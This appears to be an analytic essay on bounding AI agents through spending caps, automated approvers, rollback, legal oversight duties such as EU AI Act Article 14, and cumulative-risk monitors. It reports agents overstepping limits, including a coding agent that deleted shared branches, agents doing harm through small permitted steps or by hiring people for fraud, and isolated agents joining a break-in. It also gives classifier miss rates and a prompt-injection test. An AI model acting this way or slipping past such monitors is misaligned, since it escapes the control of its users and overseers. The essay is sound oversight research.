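In an example from Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe, a customer tells an agent to buy a large blue shirt. The agent finds the shirt, goes to the checkout and sends a request with a maximum amount, such as $80. The customer has 30 minutes to approve it, using a check such as a fingerprint. After approval, the agent receives a payment credential that works for one purchase. According to Stripe's *Enable agents to spend*, the agent never handles the customer's real card number.

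The customer's approval limits the loss to $80 but leaves the choice of shirt to the agent. If the agent buys a green one for $75 by mistake, Link holds the customer responsible. Stripe says in *Giving agents the ability to pay* that the customer must review each request for now, but that it plans to let people set spending limits and choose when an agent can act without asking.

Businesses can already set such limits. Stripe's *Issuing for agents* shows how to give an agent its own card. Its sample settings allow only airlines and hotels and cap spending at $100 a purchase and $1,000 a month. If the wholesaler gave such a card to an agent that books staff travel, a $90 hotel room would go through, but a $140 room or a $90 pair of headphones would not. Once the agent had spent $950 in a month, the charge for a $90 room would fail too. Stripe also sends the business a request before each charge,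 so the wholesaler's software could decline a second room for the same person on the same night.

A monthly cap is necessary because an agent can make any number of small purchases. Circle issues USDC, a digital token worth about a dollar, and lets a wallet's owner cap each payment and the total for each day, week and month. If the owner sets no limit for a network, a default limit of 100 USDC a month applies there. The owner can also list the recipients an agent may pay.

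Actions that don't involve money are harder to add up. An agent allowed to read 50 customer records at a time could copy a database of 100,000 in 2,000 requests, each within its limit. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 89 sources and named two main gaps in current systems, which are limits on accumulated actions and enforcement of limits at the moment an agent acts.

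### The $250,000 tip

On 22 February 2026, a trading bot called Lobstar Wilde tried to send a stranger on the social network X a small tip in cryptocurrency, but instead sent everything it had, about $250,000 by its own account. *What happens to your money* (2026), an article from the personal finance site Finder, reports that an OpenAI employee had built the bot days earlier with $50,000 and told it to "make no mistakes".

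That instruction did not limit the bot, because no separate mechanism enforced it. A cap of $100 per payment would have made the loss 2,500 times smaller, if it covered every kind of token the bot held. A list of approved recipients would have prevented the payment, but it would also have stopped the bot from tipping strangers, so a cap suits this task better.

Some payment products now build in limits on AI agents set in advance. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, offers a wallet that prevents agents using it from sending money to arbitrary addresses or changing their own spending limits. Cobo, another wallet provider, fixes an agent's limits once the owner has activated them and immediately refuses any payment above the cap. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes a more general version, in which a "behavioral envelope" would specify everything an application's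 agents may do. Software outside the agents would enforce the envelope and log its use.

A spending alert is much weaker than a spending cap. Finder reports that the broker Robinhood, which lets customers connect AI trading agents, requires a separately funded account and sends a notification for each trade. The customer can lose only the money in that account, as long as the agent cannot borrow. The notifications don't block trades, so, as with live monitoring, the agent keeps trading until the customer notices a problem and disconnects it.

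Finder examined the terms of five companies that offer AI trading agents, and all five leave the risk of bad trades with the customer. The companies therefore have less reason to build strict caps than if they covered the losses, although they could still lose customers over a well-publicised mistake.

Coding agents have caused losses too. Anthropic keeps an internal log of its agents' misbehaviour. In one entry, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on a project) from a shared server. Anthropic doesn't say what damage this did. Limiting the agent's delete permission to branches on the user's own machine would have prevented the deletion.

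### Why developers are replacing approval prompts

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* reports that later versions start in auto mode on every plan. One reason is that an agent stops work while it waits for approval. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* says Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. Some customers run agents overnight and review the finished work in the morning.

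Another reason is that people approve almost every permission prompt. Users accept 97% of them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), up from the 93% that the company reported earlier. Most commands are safe, so that figure alone does not prove carelessness. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for whole tasks. Many of those rejections probably reflect a preference for another approach, but they do suggest that people pay more attention to one large decision than to many small ones.

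Anthropic also ran an experiment in which it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. Only 143 of the 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. People who see many requests stop reading them, a problem called *approval fatigue*. Citigroup's trader similarly dismissed his soft warnings with one click.

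The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. They also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful.

Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%) and missed 116. Testers caught only six of those 116, so requiring approval from both the classifier and a person would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%. If the classifier and the testers had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116, so some commands were probably hard for both to recognise.

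Users were loosening their own limits before auto mode existed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share had risen above 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving actions beforehand to monitoring the agent as it runs, which works only while they are at the screen.

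By June 2026, 5% of active command-line users had a rule that allowed any command, and another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Auto mode suspends such broad rules, so for users who had them it is stricter than their previous setup, even though they see fewer prompts.

Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in longer sessions with fewer interruptions, also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

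### How often do automated approvers make mistakes?

Anthropic's classifier misses very different shares of dangerous actions in different tests:

| Test | Share missed |
|---|---|
| 52 dangerous actions from real sessions at Anthropic | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| 1,053 dangerous commands in the experiment with testers | 11% |
| Attacks by the safety firm Apollo Research, after Anthropic improved the classifier | 7% |

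The first result comes closest to ordinary use, but it is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed change has not agreed to let it overwrite the change's history.

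Anthropic could catch more dangerous actions by accepting more false alarms. The classifier makes a quick decision about each action, then rechecks any it flagged. The quick decision alone missed 6.6% of the 52 dangerous actions and blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. The second check reduced false alarms to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. A company that mainly feared a rare disaster might prefer to use the quick decision alone.

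Anthropic also commissioned a test of *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against its newest models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against an OpenAI model with its own automatic reviewer. But only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the Claude models without auto mode, so most of the resistance comes from the models rather than from auto mode.

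An independent study, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, used deliberately ambiguous tasks and found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic had. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives the study's rate as 81% across 128 scenarios. One cause was that edits inside the project folder never reach the classifier. Version control makes these edits easy to undo, but this does not help if an edited file changes a live system before anyone reviews it.

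A classifier can also misclassify a command because the command's text doesn't always show what it will do. Wu and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs "make clean", which is commonly used to delete temporary files. What it deletes depends on a separate file in the project, so the same command can remove temporary files in one project and the source code and its entire history in another.

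The Caper system runs each command before deciding whether to keep its changes. It saves a copy of the agent's isolated environment, then runs the command in the original and records which files it changed, which passwords it read and which outside addresses it tried to contact. A second AI model compares these effects with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, Caper restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

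On tasks where a harmless-looking tool secretly destroyed a file, harm occurred in 7.8% of cases with Caper and in at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. Caper wrongly blocked 1.0% of matching tasks in which the tool was safe. Wu and colleagues built this set of tasks themselves, but Caper also did best on a set that others had designed, with harm in 6.7% of cases compared with at least 14.8% with the other systems.

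Rollback of this kind works only inside the isolated environment. Caper cannot take back an email or a payment, so it disables outside connections while it tries a command. Such actions still need a person's approval or a cap, but they may be rare. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, which used Claude to classify nearly a million tool calls, found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Asking for approval of only those would produce eight prompts per 1,000 actions, few enough that people might read them.

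### Singapore's rules for loosening approval

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has published some of the most detailed guidance on combining these parts. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) tells organisations to give an agent only the tools and data its task requires. It recommends fixed rules over instructions in a prompt. If an agent should not use a tool, the organisation should block the tool with access controls rather than rely on the agent to obey.

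The framework keeps human approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions. If the approver cannot be reached, the system should refuse the action. Organisations should also audit the approvers by tracking how often they reject or change an action and how quickly they respond. A very low rejection rate may mean approvers are not reading what they approve, so the 3% rate among Claude Code users would be a reason to investigate.

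IMDA gives the example of Dayos, a company that uses an agent to handle internal IT requests. Dayos sorted the requests by how serious a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles the safest 60%, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer checks a sample of its records every two weeks. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. The agent is not allowed to work on the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

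Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director specifies which employee records the agent may use and sets a ceiling for the total transfer, equal to base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those bounds and records every step, including blocked ones, in a log that nobody can alter. If salaries total $500,000 and the margin is 5%, the ceiling is $525,000. That would stop an error that doubled everyone's pay, but it would allow a $20,000 overpayment to one person, which someone would have to find in the log.

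The 2026 Singapore Consensus says that organisations can relax approval requirements as an agent shows that it is reliable, so that greater autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". It says developers should base the change on data about the agent's performance. Its more than 100 contributors include researchers, AI developers and government bodies.

The length of record an agent needs depends on how rare its failures have to be. If each action fails independently with probability p, the chance of n actions without a failure is (1 − p)^n. For 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, an agent therefore needs a clean record of about

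n ≈ 3/p

An agent would need 3,000 actions to show a failure rate below one in 1,000, and 3 million to show one below one in a million. It could earn permission to reset passwords in a few weeks, but it might never take enough high-stakes actions to earn permission to change security settings.

The reviewers who produce the record also have to notice failures. If they notice only 13.6% of them, as in Anthropic's experiment, an agent needs about 22,000 apparently clean actions to provide as much evidence as 3,000 would under perfect review. A long history of approved prompts is therefore weak evidence of reliability, and a smaller number of carefully checked actions would be better.

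Claude Code's new default does not follow the Consensus closely. A new user starts in auto mode before the agent has done any work on that user's projects, so the evidence for trusting it comes from Anthropic's tests and other people's sessions. That evidence is most useful for projects similar to the ones in the tests. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves. An old record is also weaker evidence for a new model, which may fail in ways its predecessor did not.

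## Does the law accept limits and later review as human control?

Anthropic can decide how much approval Claude Code asks for, but the law requires human oversight for some uses of AI. The main example is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers "high-risk" systems, such as AI that screens job applicants, assesses borrowers or serves as a safety component in a medical device. Article 14 does not cover the wholesaler's purchasing program or most coding agents.

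Suppose the wholesaler also uses an AI agent to fill 40 warehouse jobs. The agent sorts 2,000 applications, inviting some people to interview and rejecting others. A recruitment manager lets it reject people only for listed reasons, such as having no forklift licence, and it must refer unclear cases to her. If it rejects more than 300 people in a day, it pauses until she restarts it. On Fridays she reads one rejection in twenty.

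### The five abilities in Article 14

The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the law as amended in July 2026, says people must be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively "during the period in which they are in use". The company that develops the system (the *provider*) must enable overseers to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| What the overseer must be able to do | What limits and later review offer |
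|---|---|
| Understand the system and detect anomalies | The Friday sample reveals patterns, but only after the agent has acted |
| Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily | Fewer prompts mean less approval fatigue, but a run of clean weeks may breed trust |
| Interpret the output correctly | The manager can do this if the agent records its reasons |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output "in any particular situation" | She can do this for referred cases, and for others while a rejection is still reversible |
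| Interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state | The daily threshold helps, but she also needs a stop button |

The fourth ability is the hardest to provide. If the manager finds a wrongful rejection on Friday but filled the last job on Wednesday, she can only apologise. She could overrule any rejection if the agent waited a week before sending it, though she would still have to notice the mistake. The fifth ability depends largely on the task. When the recruitment agent stops, the remaining applications wait, but a payroll agent that stops halfway leaves half the staff unpaid.

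Oversight must also match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Article 14 doesn't set a form of oversight for each level of risk or autonomy, so a company could give a more autonomous system tighter limits instead of requiring more approvals. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it. A hard limit can be a built-in measure, but the five abilities are for the people overseeing the system, so a limit that nobody oversees would not be enough.

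### Logs, monitoring and deadlines

Other parts of the Act deal with review more directly. Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs have to help people identify risks, notice substantial changes to the system and monitor how it operates.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must monitor the system and suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk. They must also keep the logs they control for at least six months, which is a short time for harm that builds up slowly. If the wholesaler reviewed its hiring once a year and deleted logs after six months, half the year's records would be gone before the review.

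Providers have their own review duty. The European Commission's *Article 72* requires them to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform, including, where relevant, how those systems interact with other AI systems. A provider that sells the same recruitment agent to 500 companies might therefore find a bias too small for any one company to detect.

The Act is less clear about how much deployers must do. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis of the Act, argues that providers must design oversight measures but deployers don't have to implement them. That reading seems too narrow. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, and its mention of their freedom to organise how they implement the provider's oversight measures suggests that the drafters expected them to implement those measures. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, advises that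 deployers need a named reviewer with authority to decide, a trigger for intervention, an escalation route and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. It says an organisational chart does not prove oversight.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

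A system already on the market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the provider can keep selling new copies of it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A recruitment agent launched in November 2027 could therefore avoid Article 14 for a while, but AI products change so often that the exemption may not last long.

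### Two readings of Article 14

Baum and colleagues, whose theory of oversight relies on instructions set in advance, argue that this approach is compatible with Article 14. They say that records people can inspect help them understand and monitor the agent, and that instructions expressed as reasons help them interpret what it did. Triggers that hand control to a person, and the power to revise the instructions, help people override and interrupt the agent. Their comparison with Article 14 does not cover automation bias.

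The wording of the law gives some support to the view that limits set in advance and later review count as human control. For remote biometric identification, Article 14 requires at least two people to confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. The drafters could have required real-time approval for other high-risk systems too, but they did not. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper on penalties and AI oversight, similarly interprets the article as requiring that a person be able to override the system, but not that they be present.

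On the stricter reading, agreeing to the agent's work before it starts is not enough. Article 14 refers to oversight during use and to overriding the output in a particular situation, which nobody can do before that situation arises. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that later review also falls short when an irreversible action, such as sending an email or changing a live database, leaves an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The system then needs a way for people to intervene in real time, such as a confirmation prompt or an undo function. Zhu and Cai call it "notification rather than control" when an agent asks only after it has done something irreversible.

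The same paper on EU law distinguishes permission from authority. A limit can block forbidden actions, but it cannot ensure that the right person judges an important action it allows. Two actions of the same type may also carry different risks. A loan application that scores just below the cut-off deserves closer attention than one that scores far below it, even though the same rule permits the agent to reject both.

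The two readings conflict less than they appear to. The wholesaler's arrangement has a list of permitted reasons, a daily threshold and a route to a person for unclear cases, so it arguably satisfies Article 14, provided that she can reverse rejections in time. Without the threshold, the referrals and a stop button, her only act of control would be her agreement on Monday, and the arrangement would fail on either reading. Adding real-time intervention need not cause much disruption. *AI Agents Under EU Law* suggests pausing only the steps that depend on a disputed action, so the agent could hold one rejection while continuing to schedule interviews.

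*Regulating AI Agents* casts doubt on whether providers can meet the requirements for AI agents at all. Article 14 assumes that people can understand the system's behaviour as it happens and can stop or reverse it, but an agent may have no safe state to return to. Courts cannot settle these questions until the duties take effect.

### The applicant's right to a human decision

The manager could satisfy Article 14 and still break the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since 2018. Article 14 concerns the oversight of a whole system, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR protects the person affected by a single decision.

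Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Rejection for a job can be such a decision. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their side, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene.

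Reviewing a sample does not satisfy this right. If the manager reads 5% of rejections, an applicant has a 95% chance that nobody looked at hers, and a low error rate in the sample does not resolve her complaint. But the human intervention can come after the automated decision, so the GDPR accepts later review in some cases, as long as the person affected can choose which decision gets reviewed. The AI Act makes this right easier to use, because deployers of systems like this one will have to tell applicants about the systems.

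Adding a person who approves everything does not necessarily avoid Article 22 of the GDPR. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score, as the German agency SCHUFA does, is itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on the score when deciding on a loan.

### Bounds on weapons

The AI Act does not cover AI used exclusively for military purposes, but armed forces have used limits set in advance for decades. A warship's crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, so they can switch on a defensive gun that selects targets and fires at them by itself. They control it largely by deciding when it operates, where it may fire and what it treats as a target.

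The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each target. An autonomous weapon must complete its attack within a time and area consistent with what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from the operator. This rule combines a limit with a trigger for human intervention, much as Baum and colleagues propose for AI agents.

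US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It exempts some systems that defend crewed ships and occupied bases against sudden attacks, but only if they fire at equipment, such as incoming missiles, and are supervised by an operator who can override them.

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants stricter, legally binding rules. In 2021, it recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot adequately predict. For the rest, it recommended four kinds of restriction:

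- Limits on the types of target, for example to objects that are military by nature.
- Limits on the duration, area and scale of use.
- Limits on the situation, such as using the weapon only where no civilians are present.
- Human supervision, with the ability to intervene and switch the weapon off in time.

Limits on area and duration work together. Suppose a weapon searches for radar trucks, and civilian trucks that its sensors would mistake for them appear at a rate of 0.02 per square kilometre per hour. Then:

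expected false targets = area × duration × 0.02

On average, a half-hour search of 10 square kilometres would encounter 0.1 false targets, while a five-hour search of 100 square kilometres would encounter ten. The commander's knowledge of the area also becomes less reliable over time, so a short mission keeps the attack closer to the situation she judged.

A limit on target type fails if its definition is too broad. In March 2003, a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet near the Kuwaiti border and killed both crew members. The system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. A British board of inquiry found that the criteria for this category were based on many such missiles from around the world and should have been much tighter, given the known threat from Iraq.

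In 2026, the United States and China both endorsed human control without defining it. After Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI at a summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement. According to China's account, AI should stay "always under human control". Either phrase could describe a person who approves each target or a commander who sets an area and a time limit. The two governments were more specific in 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

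### Who answers for harm within the limits?

Suppose an AI agent directs automated forklifts in the wholesaler's warehouse. The site manager sets a speed limit of 8 km/h, and the provider's instructions allow up to 12. A forklift travelling at 7 km/h hits a visitor and breaks his leg. The forklift stayed within the limit, but this does not settle who is responsible.

If the manager knew that visitors often crossed that aisle and that 8 km/h was too fast to stop, she was negligent in setting the limit. If the limit was reasonable but the software failed to react to a visible person, the provider is at fault. Baum and colleagues, writing about moral responsibility, consider a third case in which the person who set the limits did everything right. They argue that she does not deserve blame but still owes an explanation, because she had the opportunity to take precautions against that type of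 harm. She and the provider can each be fully answerable for the same accident, but Baum and colleagues do not settle who should pay.

The law can make the provider pay without proof of negligence. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt the revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defects. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, the directive gives claimants access to evidence and lets courts presume a defect, or a link between the defect and the harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The provider can try to rebut the presumption, but it can't reduce what it owes the visitor by showing that the manager's limit contributed to the accident. It may be able to recover some of the money from the wholesaler.

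The directive covers injuries and some damage to property and data, but not purely financial losses. It would help the visitor but not an applicant who lost wages after a wrongful rejection, or a business whose agent spent too much. The applicant and the business would have to rely on contracts, discrimination law or national rules on negligence. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims involving AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

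The person who set the limits is the easiest to find, because good records of oversight include her name. *AI Agents Under EU Law* cites legal scholar Melanie Fink's warning that an overseer can become a "liability sponge", held responsible for failures she could not realistically have prevented. Financial regulators have usually held the firm responsible. Knight Capital, Merrill Lynch and Citigroup paid penalties for their own control failures, which gave their managers a reason to fix the systems as well as to find the employee who made the mistake.

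A deployer that writes its own limits could also take on the provider's legal duties. Under the AI Act, this happens if the deployer makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system, meaning a change that the provider's original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Baum and colleagues consider it an open question whether setting an agent's instructions could count. Limiting a forklift to 8 km/h, within the range that the provider assessed, probably would not count, but raising the limit to 20 km/h might.

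## Do limits still bind when the task is open-ended?

A speed limit on a forklift works because software can measure speed, and a slower forklift stops sooner and does less damage if it hits someone. An AI agent that answers a researcher's email has no single quantity like speed that rises as it gets closer to doing harm. Its task is open-ended, so nobody can list the possible actions and outcomes in advance. In such a task, an agent can do serious damage while staying within every limit set for it.

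### What a limit needs

A limit holds some measured variable x at or below a level c. Let h(a) be the harm that results from a course of action a. The limit still allows every course of action that keeps x within bounds, so

worst remaining harm = the largest h(a) among all a with x(a) ≤ c

The limit is useful if this worst case is one that people can accept. That requires three things of the variable:

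1. A machine can measure it in time to block the action.
2. It is tied to the harm, so serious harm is rare while the variable stays within the limit.
3. It is hard to keep within the limit while doing the harm, even for a system that is pushing towards a goal.

The third condition is separate from the second because pressure can break the link between a variable and a harm. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) cites an example from the economists Holmström and Milgrom. Test scores may be a fair measure of what pupils have learned, but if teachers' pay depends on them, teachers have a reason to spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving. Similarly, a cap of 50 emails a day would stop a faulty program that keeps repeating itself, but it would do little to restrain a sales agent that has learned to mislead customers, because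 one email is enough to mislead someone.

For a fuel tank, engineers can work out the worst harm a limit still allows. If the level stays below 20 metres, the tank doesn't overflow. For an open-ended task, nobody can list every possible action or find the most harmful one. People can still set limits, but they don't know how much protection those limits provide. It then matters more whether someone can reverse a harmful action, and whether the system has a safe state to stop in.

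### Four tasks compared

| | Routing share orders | Controlling reactor temperature | Managing correspondence | Running a research project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a machine measure the variable? | Yes: price, size, position, loss | Yes: temperature | Partly: recipients, number of messages | Partly: spending, quantities of chemicals |
| Is it tied to the harm? | Closely, for the firm's own losses | Closely, if engineers understand the reaction | Loosely | Closely for accidents, hardly at all for wrong conclusions |
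| Is it hard to satisfy while doing the harm? | Mostly | Yes | No | Only for accidents |
| Can someone reverse the harm? | Sometimes | No | Rarely | Sometimes |
| Is there a defined safe state? | Partly: orders stop, but positions remain | Usually: cooled and shut down | Partly: messages stop, but deadlines pass | It depends on the stage |

Preset limits work well for order routing because they cap quantities closely tied to the harm. Besides a kill switch, the Chicago Fed listed three controls that might have contained Knight Capital's loss: caps on the number of orders in a given period, on the position a firm can build up in a day, and on the money it can lose. A program with a $1 million loss limit can't lose $10 million unless prices jump before it can close its positions, but these caps do little against spoofing.

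A limit on reactor temperature works even better, because a controller that stays within it cannot overheat the reactor. This requires the engineers to know the reaction well enough to define a safe operating envelope.

Software can count messages, check addresses and search for words such as "confidential", but the harm a message does depends on what it means to the people involved. A short, polite email to a permitted address can reveal a secret, and the sender cannot take it back.

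Limits can govern some parts of a research project but not others. Zhu and Cai point out that the instruction "Run the experiment" doesn't specify chemical quantities, maintenance windows or which anomaly calls for an evacuation. People can define all of these and use interlocks to enforce them, but an interlock can't determine whether the conclusions are right. An agent can follow the protocol and obtain a valid measurement, yet still have investigated the wrong question. In January 2026, the team behind A-Lab, an automated laboratory that makes inorganic materials, published a correction that revised its claims about how new the materials were and how well the syntheses had worked. Limits on the laboratory's equipment could not have prevented those errors.

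### Harm in small permitted steps

The secretary agent that Baum and colleagues imagine broke no rule when it turned away too many of a research leader's students. Suppose it receives 60 meeting requests in a week, 15 of them from students, and declines 12 from students and 12 from other people. It has refused 80% of the students' requests and 27% of the rest. A limit of ten refusals a day would never take effect, because the agent averages fewer than five. The agent also forwards an unpublished manuscript whenever a colleague has a good reason to see it. The research leader might have agreed each time, but after half a dozen times, confidential work is circulating far more widely than she would have allowed.

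One exchange told the Chicago Fed that it could not detect a program building up a position slowly. This is a similar problem, because small orders spread over time may barely move prices. Futures markets deal with slow accumulation through position limits, which work because contracts of one type are all alike and software can add them up. Refusals are harder to add up, because two refusals to a student about to miss a deadline may matter more than ten to journalists.

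In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) tested a way to track accumulated risk. They define safety drift as a sequence in which every action is safe in its immediate context but the whole sequence breaks a safety rule. For example, an agent reads a confidential file, writes a summary and emails it to someone outside the company. Their monitor tracks the most sensitive data the agent has seen, the most powerful tool it has used and whether its actions can be undone. It then uses earlier runs to estimate the chance of a violation within the next few steps.

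The researchers ran an agent 357 times across 40 simulated office tasks and tested the monitor on 72 of those runs. It detected 94.7% of the runs that ended in a violation, on average 3.7 steps before the violation, and wrongly flagged 11.8% of the safe runs. An AI model that judged each step in isolation detected only 52.6% of the runs with violations and wrongly flagged 38.2% of the safe ones.

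Violations occurred in all 100 runs of research and communication tasks, but in only 3% to 4% of runs that involved debugging code or administering computer systems. The 100% figure probably overstates the danger because Dhodapkar and Pishori's labels depended mostly on which tools and files the agent used. Their classifier could not check whether the agent had removed the confidential details from an email, so an agent that had removed them properly could still be counted as a violator.

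They also conclude that every unsupervised agent will eventually violate safety. This follows from their model, in which a violation is possible from every state and permanent once it happens, so its probability approaches 100% as the number of steps grows. Real tasks end, but longer ones carry more risk. If each step carried an independent 1% chance of a violation, the chance of at least one would be about 8% after eight steps, the average length of these runs, and 63% after 100.

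A hard limit can prevent this kind of leak if it takes into account what the agent has already done. For instance, once the agent has opened a confidential file, software could block all its emails to outsiders until a person approves them. But someone has to label the file as confidential and foresee the dangerous combination. The research leader had no label for neglected students until she saw the pattern.

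### Harm in a dimension nobody limited

An agent can also do harm without being hostile to its user, by neglecting something its instructions leave out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a user who cares about several attributes of the world but gives a machine an objective that includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another. They prove that if the machine optimises its objective fully and settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the machine could take resources from that attribute to improve an included one.

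Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of their four scores, and the squares of those scores cannot add up to more than 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the objective, because well-being is extremely hard to measure. Suppose the site starts with the scores in the first row below and no score can fall below zero.

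| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 18 |
| A possible state partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| After full optimisation | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 |
| After full optimisation, with well-being kept at 4 or above | 6.48 | 6.48 | 0 | 4 | 16.96 |

Designers who checked the site partway might conclude that the objective was working, since the total had risen from 18 to 20. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simulation, the total also rose at first and then fell.

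In the last row, a minimum of 4 for well-being prevents most of the loss, but well-being then falls to 4, and diversity, which has no minimum, still falls to zero. To enforce this limit, the designers also have to measure well-being, which they left out of the objective because they couldn't measure it easily.

A second theorem shows that full optimisation pushes value to the user below any given level when two conditions hold. First, for every level of value, the achievable states that are at least that good must form a closed and bounded set, which roughly means that no state with an extreme amount of one attribute can still be good overall. Second, the neglected attribute must be able to fall far enough.

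These theorems assume a machine that never stops optimising. An agent that books a meeting and moves on to the next email puts much less pressure on whatever its instructions leave out. The theorems are more worrying when someone tells an agent to raise sales as far as possible over a year.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the user can benefit, at least in theory, if she updates the objective at regular intervals in response to the state of the world. In the example, the designers would add diversity and well-being to the objective when they saw those scores falling. This supports combining limits with later review, but the reviewers have to look at attributes the objective doesn't mention before the damage is too great.

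### Limits divided among many agents

A trading firm whose five brokers each cap its exposure at $10 million can build up $50 million of exposure without breaking a limit. To enforce an overall cap, someone has to add up the positions. The Chicago Fed found that some exchanges reported completed trades almost instantly, while others took hours or waited until the end of the day. Unless the firm counts its own orders before sending them, its total won't be up to date until the slowest exchange has reported.

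Instructions can also get lost as work passes between AI agents. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) calls this constraint drift, "the loss of operational force of a safety constraint" over the course of the agents' work. Suppose the research leader tells her secretary agent that a manuscript is confidential. The agent asks a second agent for a summary, and a third agent uses the summary in a conference invitation. If the warning isn't passed on with the text, the third agent has no reason to leave anything out. The paper cites AgentLeak, a benchmark that found that private information often leaks through messages between agents, shared memory and requests to tools. An audit of only the final outputs misses these leaks.

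Zhu and Cai propose that authority should shrink, or at least never grow, each time one agent delegates to another. An agent with a $100 budget that hands work to ten others would have to divide the $100 among them. If each received its own $100 limit, together they could spend $1,000.

An agent may also delegate to people. On the marketplace RentAHuman, agents can post jobs, choose applicants and pay them. Zhu and Cai cite a study by Pulak Mehta of 303 jobs on the site, about a third of which came through channels meant for software. The jobs included credential fraud and impersonation. If software prevents an agent from opening an account in a false name, the agent could pay someone to do it without breaking any limit on its own tool use.

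Separate limits also depend on the agents being separate. However, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents took part in a July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### Why no list of rules is complete

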